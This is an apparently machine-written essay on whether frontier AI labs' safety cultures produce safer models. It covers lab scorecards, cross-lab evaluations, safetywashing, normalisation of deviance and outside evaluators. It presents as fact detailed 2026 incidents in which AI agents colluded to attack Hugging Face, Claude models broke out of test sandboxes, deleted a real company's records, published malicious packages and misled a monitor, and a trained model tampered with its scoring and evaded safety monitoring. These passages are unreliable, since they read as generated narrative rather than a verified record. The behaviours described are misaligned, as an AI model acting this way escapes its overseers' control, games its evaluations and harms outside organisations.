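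In 2016, Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the rule that software problems take longer to fix the longer they go unnoticed, using records from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. Problems that went unnoticed until later stages did not take consistently or substantially longer to fix. They concluded that the rule might be a relic of older ways of working, or might apply only to some kinds of project.

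All the teams in the study used an unusual method that makes engineers review their own work and record their time in detail, so they may have caught the worst problems before those became expensive to fix. The records also mainly cover work before release, while the 100-fold claim is about fixes after it. These limits weaken the result, but the study is still good evidence against treating the claim as a general law.

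The effort needed to fix a language model late depends on the fault, since correcting a filter takes far less work than pretraining again. A lab can estimate this effort for itself, and its estimate is a much better argument for early work than a ratio from 1970s software.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed the idea, found that people in them worried about small errors, distrusted simple explanations and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. In one example, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the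 flight deck. The crew sent aircraft to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day the seaman's commander praised him at a ceremony.

A lab would do well to treat its staff like that. But the researchers picked these organisations because they had succeeded, which is the reverse of the problem with the Columbia investigation, which started from a failure. Organisations that had disasters may have had many of the same habits. To find out, somebody would have to choose organisations without knowing their accident records, then compare the habits of those that failed with those that didn't.

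A clean safety record can also be due largely to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's control of nuclear weapons and found a long series of close calls, although there had never been an accidental nuclear war. Leveson and her colleagues added that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can stop flying when conditions are bad, because its main job is training. That makes it a weak example for a company that would lose customers by stopping.

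### What transfers to AI?

Researchers can study safety climate in ordinary workplaces because these have many groups and many small accidents. Labs also have some small accidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions, models rigging their tests and staff running evaluations on the wrong copy of a model. A large lab could survey its training teams every few months, count the accidents that follow each survey and see whether teams with better scores had fewer. It should take the counts from automatic logs, since staff in a bad culture may report the least.

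*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors assess safety culture periodically, on the grounds that it changes slowly. Periodic assessments may be too infrequent for a frontier lab. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate scores predicted injuries less well over longer periods, and OpenAI moved its safety organisation twice in less than two years.

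Comparing labs with each other is much harder. Morrow and colleagues had 63 sites, so a correlation of about 0.25 was enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With five labs, the correlation would have to be about 0.88, far stronger than any found in research on safety climate.

The effect of safety culture is hardest to measure for catastrophes. Suppose a lab with a poor culture causes one every 100 years on average, and a good culture halves the risk. Five labs with poor cultures would have about a 61% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe (0.99⁵⁰), and five with good cultures would have about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of which kind of culture the labs had, although the difference would matter a great deal to everyone else.

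A low rate of small accidents doesn't necessarily mean that large ones are unlikely, because the two may have different causes. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries, such as falls, as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. A lab could make the same mistake by tracking rude answers, which are frequent and easy to measure, and concluding from a drop in them that its models are unlikely to escape.

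Design changes have an advantage because engineers can often test them without waiting for an accident. Google could check that Rust's compiler rejects a dangerous program, and a lab can check whether a determined attacker can get an agent out of its sandbox or retrain a model to recover filtered knowledge. Culture still affects whether anyone runs those tests and what happens when one fails. But a lab can show outsiders the test results long before it could show that its culture had prevented a catastrophe.

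## Do labs with stronger safety practices produce safer systems?

To answer this, researchers have to compare each lab's safety practices with its models' behavior. Three groups have scored the labs' practices. Evidence about the models' behavior comes from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's systems, from independent testers, and from several incidents in 2026 in which models reached computers outside their tests.

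### Grading the labs on paper

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and harm that models have already done. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

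Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral scored lowest with 0.33. On some indicators, companies earned credit for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, by answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the written safety frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better without devising new ones. SaferAI had helped write the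 framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.

On one criterion, risk culture, NVIDIA scored 75% for describing regular safety drills and making risk part of its engineers' daily work. Anthropic scored 50% for mandatory security training, and xAI scored 50% for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. xAI's score is hard to take as a measure of its culture, since former employees were calling its safety organisation dead a few months later. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they write. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

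*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, and the average was 53%.

Fourteen of the 16 companies got full credit for marking AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of the 16 don't make models that produce either, so some got credit without doing anything. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, but some of them may have good security and have lost the point because they would rather not describe it. Only Google and Inflection, a much smaller company, earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, while OpenAI, the top scorer, did not.

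| Company | Safety index, 2026 | Framework score, 2025 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |

The three scorecards broadly agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because all three depend mainly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed safety frameworks. A lab with good technical writers would probably do well on all of them. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims, and that looking for documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

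A disclosure in August 2026 showed that a scorecard can miss a long lapse in a lab's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biology filters that Amodei cited as one of Anthropic's sacrifices did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But two months before the disclosure, the index's reviewers had given the company their highest grade for safety frameworks, and they could not have learned of the lapse by reading the framework.

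### What happened when two labs swapped models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A version of Claude created difficult situations and played the other people in them, over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the results with the tested model's identity withheld.

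OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the worst cases, models first urged a user with delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few messages later. The researchers praise o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, in their summary but later group it with the weaker ones.

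OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. On questions likely to make a model invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and invented more. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first.

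Both companies warned against treating the results as a precise comparison, since each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. The exercise is still useful because neither company could choose the other's questions, but it doesn't support ranking the two labs. Their framework scores differ by one point, and both received a C+ in the institute's next index, so the scorecards gave little reason to expect either lab to do better.

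OpenAI was selling o3 and GPT-4.1 at the same time, under the same framework and the same executives, yet GPT-4.1 was far more likely to help a simulated terrorist. A grade for the whole company can't explain that difference. OpenAI's explanation is that models that reason before answering tended to be safer across the tests. But o4-mini and Opus 4 were exceptions, so reasoning doesn't reliably make a model safer.

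### Does effort make safeguards stronger?

The clearest link between a company's practices and the safety of its systems is in safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models and found ways around the safeguards of every one, but some took far more work than others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's biology safeguards and more than seven hours for the other's. The Institute attributed such differences largely to how much effort each developer had put into its safeguards, and found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

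FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has used this kind of test to rank models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how it tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost is easier to interpret than a pass rate, since a safeguard that costs a few pounds to beat gives little protection even if most attempts fail. FAR.AI also points out that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker can choose any company's product, so one lab's work may make its own model safer without making the public much safer.

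These tests measure a fairly direct effect. A company that spends more on blocking biology requests blocks them more effectively. The tests don't show that a company with a good whistleblowing policy or a detailed safety framework has a model that behaves well when nobody is attacking it.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Comparisons between labs have another problem, which Richard Ren and colleagues named "safetywashing" in 2024. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, and found that results on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. A company could therefore raise a model's safety scores by making it more capable in general, then present the increase as progress on safety.

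One example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, correlated with capability because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A narrower measure of calibration barely correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

Suppose models that gain 10 points of capability usually gain 8 points on some safety test. If a new model gains 10 points of capability and 9 of safety, only one of those 9 points is left for the lab's safety work to explain. The other 8 still benefit users, since a model that gives fewer wrong answers about medicines is safer, but any lab that trained a stronger model would have gained them, whatever its safety practices.

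This matters for the institute's index because one of its six areas, current harms, relies heavily on safety benchmarks. The average of a company's grades in the other five areas gives a rough score for its practices. Across the nine companies, the correlation between this score and the grade for current harms is about 0.74, and with nine companies a correlation above about 0.67 is unlikely to be chance. On the face of it, labs with better practices have safer systems.

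The result is weaker evidence than it appears. The same panel graded all six areas, so a reviewer who admired a company might have been generous throughout. The current harms area covers some practices, such as watermarking, as well as outcomes. The companies at the top of the index also make some of the most capable models, so safetywashing could explain the correlation. Meta, which has a published framework and much better grades for practice, got a D− for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies with no published framework, each got a C−.

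The index's reviewers share some of these doubts. They described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality", and one accused companies of safety-washing when they market their products as safer than others with nearly the same large risks. More elaborate tests of behaviour also have limits. Anthropic says evaluations such as Petri, its tool for automatically auditing models, "are only proxies for real-world misalignment".

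### When the tests reached real systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported that models had reached outside systems during tests. These incidents unintentionally gave outsiders a harder test of the labs' practices, because they happened on real computers and don't depend on anyone's benchmark.

The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's August review found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI had sealed the test environment, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw.

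Anthropic started checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later it announced three incidents, and it found a fourth in August. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database.

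Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had hardened its own systems since the spring but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, it automatically reviewed only a sample of the records, after the run. The company now asks partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to state in the instructions what the model may touch, and to watch the run as it happens.

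Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that everything it saw was a simulation. Anthropic later replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

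The model's reasoning can mislead other models too. When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on the old records, one type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's real-time monitors did catch the behaviour.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its rules. The fourth incident took place in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter gave April as the date of the earliest incident. The January incident strengthens the complaint because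 it went unnoticed for longer than any the letter mentioned.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an incident during a cybersecurity exercise in which it deliberately gave models internet access. Over 122 runs, it counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR had published its findings on OpenAI when Anthropic was still planning an outside review of its own, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Until METR reports, nearly everything known about Anthropic's four cases comes from Anthropic.

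### Did the grades predict the incidents?

The four companies that reported these incidents are the top four in the institute's index. If a company's rank were unrelated to whether it reported an incident, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The same things that raise a company's grade probably also make it more likely to have an incident and to report it. This explanation is much more plausible than better safety practices leading to more break-ins.

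Capability is one confounder. A model must be good at hacking to break into anything, and a weak model that is just as reckless will fail unnoticed. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models of their time. Mistral's models may have avoided incidents more because of their limited abilities than because of their character.

Careful labs also run more tests, and each test is another chance for something to go wrong, so counting incidents can make the lab with the safer model look worse. Suppose one lab runs 100,000 cybersecurity exercises and its model escapes once in every 50,000. It should expect two incidents. Another lab's model escapes five times as often, once in every 10,000, but the lab runs only 5,000 exercises. That lab should expect 0.5 incidents and has about a 61% chance of seeing none (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61).

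An incident rate can be estimated for Anthropic, but it is not very informative. The company's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000 in which it thought Claude could have got onto the internet, or roughly one in 23,500. In most of those runs, the environment was probably sealed as intended. The rate at which Claude attacked a real system when it had the chance would be more useful, and it could be far higher.

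A company also has to look for incidents and then publish them, and one that never looked would have a clean record. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records. Its second covered about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. Few companies would search that thoroughly for results that could make them look bad. Companies other than the leaders also disclose incidents. The index mentions one in which Alibaba Cloud's AI agents acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

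Because one partner built all four of Anthropic's exercises, they are closer to one organisational failure than to four. Labs often hire the same few specialist firms, so one firm's mistake could look like a weakness at several labs. A lab can fairly be blamed for failing to check its contractor, but counting incidents would include that lapse once for every test the contractor ran.

There are also too few labs for a reliable comparison. Among the four that reported incidents, the order of their grades would perfectly match the order of their incidents' severity by chance one time in 24. There is no agreed way to rank severity either. About 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together on their attack, while each of Anthropic's runs involved a single copy of Claude, but Anthropic's models got into the systems of several organisations over months.

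The UK Institute's exercise avoids some of these problems because one tester ran it and companies couldn't choose whether to report. If Mythos 5 and Sol had equal numbers of runs and each action was independent, a split as uneven as 17 to two would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But a single run can produce many of these actions, so the split is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The result is limited evidence against the scorecards, because the model from the top-ranked lab did worse.

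This doesn't show that Anthropic's practices are worse than OpenAI's. Anthropic tested several of its models in a simulated exercise it built to resemble the one that went wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 is an outlier. As with o3 and GPT-4.1 a year earlier, models from the same lab differed greatly, so one model's result is only weak evidence about the lab that made it. Whenever the newer models did harm, their output also correctly identified the exercise as a simulation, which makes it hard to know what they would do on a real network.

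More detailed scores don't track these incidents much better than the overall grades do. The framework study's containment criterion, which covers theft and escape, seems the most relevant. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40% on it and Meta scored 10%, and all three had incidents. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, mostly for describing its encryption and security systems in detail, which is very different from monitoring what a model does during a test.

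The index's reviewers came closer to anticipating the incidents in their written comments than in their grades. A month before the attack on Hugging Face, they warned that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release. They also noted that OpenAI finished its external testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The warning about internal use applied to nearly every company, so it couldn't affect the ranking. The incidents happened at a neighbouring stage, the testing of unreleased models.

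### Flawed exercises make a worse model

Changing one practice within a lab and leaving everything else alone may be a better way to find out whether the practice works than comparing labs. Anthropic has done this with the exercises it uses for reinforcement learning.

If an exercise can be solved by cheating, or only by cheating, a model may learn that cheating works. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs of this in Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. By spring the company was producing new exercises faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic stopped changing its exercises for about a month and reviewed them all. It found problems in more than 10% of those it had been using.

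To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real exercises that its staff or monitoring software had found to be open to cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training behaved less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

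This experiment is better evidence than any of the scorecards, because the two versions of the model came from the same company and differed only in the extra training. It shows that careless training can make a model dangerous, and so that the exercises are worth checking. It doesn't show how much Anthropic's checking helped, because the experiment concentrated the worst exercises, while an ordinary run mixes them with many sound ones. Another AI model simulated all the systems that the model attacked, and Anthropic ran the experiment, which supports its own quality control.

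The experiment doesn't fully explain the real incidents either. Anthropic suspects that flawed exercises contributed to them, but found no single cause. It found biased reasoning in its training records, but this did not become more common as training went on, so the exercises don't seem to have rewarded it directly. Adding exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning, which may be why the newer models do better.

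Anthropic's checking was still imperfect after the overhaul. Its monitoring software correctly flagged some bad exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. An outsider would learn a lot about a lab from how often reviewers dismiss correct warnings, but neither the index's 37 indicators nor the 30 questions about the White House commitments include this.

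## Does a safety culture last under pressure, and who can check it?

If reviewers have dismissed twenty warnings and nothing went wrong, they may dismiss the next one, even if it is correct, because experience seems to justify it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. People depart from a safety rule, no harm follows, and the departure becomes normal practice. They then compare the next departure with that practice instead of the original rule, and the margin of safety shrinks again.

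Suppose a lab's rule is to test each model for 30 days, but managers shorten the test by a fifth at every release. Each cut looks modest compared with the previous test's length. After five releases the test lasts less than ten days (30 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 9.8), a two-thirds reduction that nobody proposed.

### Three disasters

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier labs are prone to this kind of drift no matter how capable their models become. It takes four causes of drift from earlier research. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success looks like proof that all is well. The division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them, and overseers gradually become partners of the companies they oversee.

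The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for a delay because they were worried about the O-ring seals. Managers overruled them. Engineers had openly recorded that hot gas eroded the seals on earlier flights, but the erosion came to seem acceptable because each shuttle came back safely. The 24 safe shuttle flights before the disaster were weak evidence of safety, since even if every launch carried a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

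For years, operators at Three Mile Island had improvised fixes for minor faults without systematically reporting or analysing them. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve should have warned the operators, but a valve there had been leaking for weeks and they had grown used to such readings. Someone with the right knowledge could have recognised the danger from information already available in the plant.

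Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing had wanted the MAX to count as a version of an existing plane, so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training. It added software to correct for the effect of larger engines on the plane's handling. The software began as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing then gave it more control over the plane and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and managers at the regulator overruled their own engineers.

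Barkett and colleagues emphasise that the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Good intentions therefore offer little protection against drift, and a lab's safety margins could shrink even while its staff cared a great deal about safety.

### How well does the comparison fit AI labs?

Barkett and colleagues think all four causes are at work in frontier labs. They base this on public reports and earlier research, not on new data from inside the labs, so the paper makes the comparison plausible without testing it.

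Some of the labs' record resembles what happened before earlier accidents. Before the sycophantic version of GPT-4o launched, testers had to show that something was wrong, as the Thiokol engineers did before the Challenger launch. Anthropic's reviewers treated correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, much as operators at Three Mile Island dismissed a hot pipe because they were used to it. If the newspaper reports are right, OpenAI's testing time shrank from months to days while its models became more capable.

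Normalisation explains other events less well. It requires people to see a departure and accept it, but nobody at Anthropic had noticed that some of its test environments were connected to the internet. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, instead of treating the escape as routine. If escapes were becoming normal, OpenAI's response would be expected to weaken with each one, but two pauses in two months are too few to show a trend.

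Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four problems. This is the hardest claim to accept as it stands, because independent oversight of frontier labs barely existed to begin with, and outsiders gained more access during 2026. The comparison with Boeing is still apt in another way, because labs mostly write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

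The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it likely that labs drift too. But drift alone is a poor predictor of disaster, since airlines drift and still rarely crash. Barkett and colleagues accept that their three cases, which they chose for their thorough records, can't show how often drift ends in failure.

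Drift is probably harder to notice in an AI lab than at NASA, where engineers could compare an eroded seal with a written design requirement. Labs have few mature standards, so common industry practice becomes the standard. To notice its own drift, a lab has to write down its rules and the reasons for them, then compare current practice with the original rules rather than with last month's practice.

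A company can't count on a safety culture to produce a particular result. Kroll and colleagues describe safety as something that an organisation can improve but never solve, and that needs continual effort and repair. They recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. But a curmudgeon may stop a bad launch at one company and, at another, leave managers comfortable that somebody has already raised every objection.

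### Can labs keep learning by trial and error?

OpenAI has long argued for learning from experience with released models. In essays from 2023, it wrote that laboratory tests can't reveal every way people will use or abuse a model, and that gradual releases give society time to adapt. On this view, a company that kept its models private until they were very powerful would make its first public mistakes when mistakes could do the most harm.

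David Robinson, the former safety lead who wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants, attacked iterative deployment in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, writing that "the time for trial and error is over." According to *The Indian Express*, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He described iterative deployment as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. A company that works this way will have failures, because it learns from them, and they will do more harm as its models become more capable.

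An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds back models when necessary. In saying this, the spokesperson accepted Robinson's standard and claimed that OpenAI already meets it. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had it, which partly supports the claim. But the company learned how weak its sandboxes were only after its agents had broken out of one.

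The dispute depends on whether labs learn to prevent serious failures faster than those failures become more harmful. Suppose a lab learns enough from each generation of models to cut the chance of a serious failure by 20%, while the harm from such a failure doubles. Expected harm then grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation (0.8 × 2) and is more than ten times as large after five generations. If the lab instead cuts the chance by more than half each generation, expected harm falls.

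OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if failures are noticeable and reversible, and if lessons from one model apply to a stronger one. The flattering version of GPT-4o met the first two conditions, because users complained within days and OpenAI could restore the old model. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and if a failure helped someone make a pathogen, nobody could count on reversing it.

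Robinson's argument works only if research can find serious faults without public releases. That is less certain than his comparison suggests, because aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by investigating accidents. Kroll and colleagues cite the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Stopping releases also wouldn't end trial and error inside labs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking a test inside a lab.

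Robinson's argument about catastrophic failures is strong, but gradual release still seems a reasonable way to learn about ordinary faults like flattery, provided the company tests for the problems it already suspects.

### What happens to staff who object?

Staff can sometimes see a lab's safety culture drift years before outsiders do, but some of their public warnings reveal much more than others. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, and his letter included no particular decision for Anthropic to defend or outsiders to check.

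Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI the same week and raised a more specific objection, to advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence answers, but Hitzig expected these promises to weaken as the business gave the company reasons to break them. Outsiders can test her prediction by comparing OpenAI's future advertising rules with its original ones.

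Outsiders can learn little from such resignations about how common the concerns are. People who stay may be satisfied, or they may be worried but think they can do more good inside the company. Some may not want to give up their shares.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is a more serious case, because the two sides disagree about what happened. On 1 October, OpenAI told the news agency AFP that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The company didn't name them, but The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

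The researchers gave their own account a week later. Korbak, who led the 2023 experiment on tagging pretraining data, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote on X that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

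Balesni said the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that the company was not more specific.

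Both accounts concern what the researchers told outside evaluators, but they differ on whether the researchers had permission. All three had posted about AI risk in the weeks before their dismissal, and Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This counts against the idea that OpenAI dismissed them simply for criticising it in public. It doesn't show that they broke a rule, which only someone who had seen the messages could judge.

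The dismissals, even if justified, may discourage other staff from reporting safety problems. An engineer who finds a hole in a sandbox and wants to tell METR now has to guess which detail might get her fired. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing, and let staff take them to someone outside the management chain under pressure to launch. OpenAI could similarly let an outside lawyer examine the evidence for the dismissals and publish a conclusion.

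### Can six people check a lab from the inside?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with almost the same access as an employee. They could look for drift in the lab's safety culture without relying on staff to resign in protest. Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge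 in public without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

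METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But labs give it access to models and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, and Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though a much weaker one than a firm that depended on Anthropic's fees would have.

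Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

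Krell is right about the volume of material. Reading one record a minute for eight hours a day, the six evaluators would need nearly 13 years of working days to read the 9.2 million records that Claude reviewed in Anthropic's second search for incidents. They could read a random sample instead, which works for common faults. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an example of a fault that appears in 1% of records, but about a 0.3% chance if the fault appears in one record in 100,000.

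Evaluators therefore have to give much of the reading to AI. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack did so during their six days on site. They acknowledged that their AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

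Six people could check whether a company follows its own rules much more easily than they could find rare faults in a model. They can read a policy, ask the people it applies to what they do in practice, and count the exceptions.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

In May 2026, before it had anyone embedded at Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, and METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the survey.

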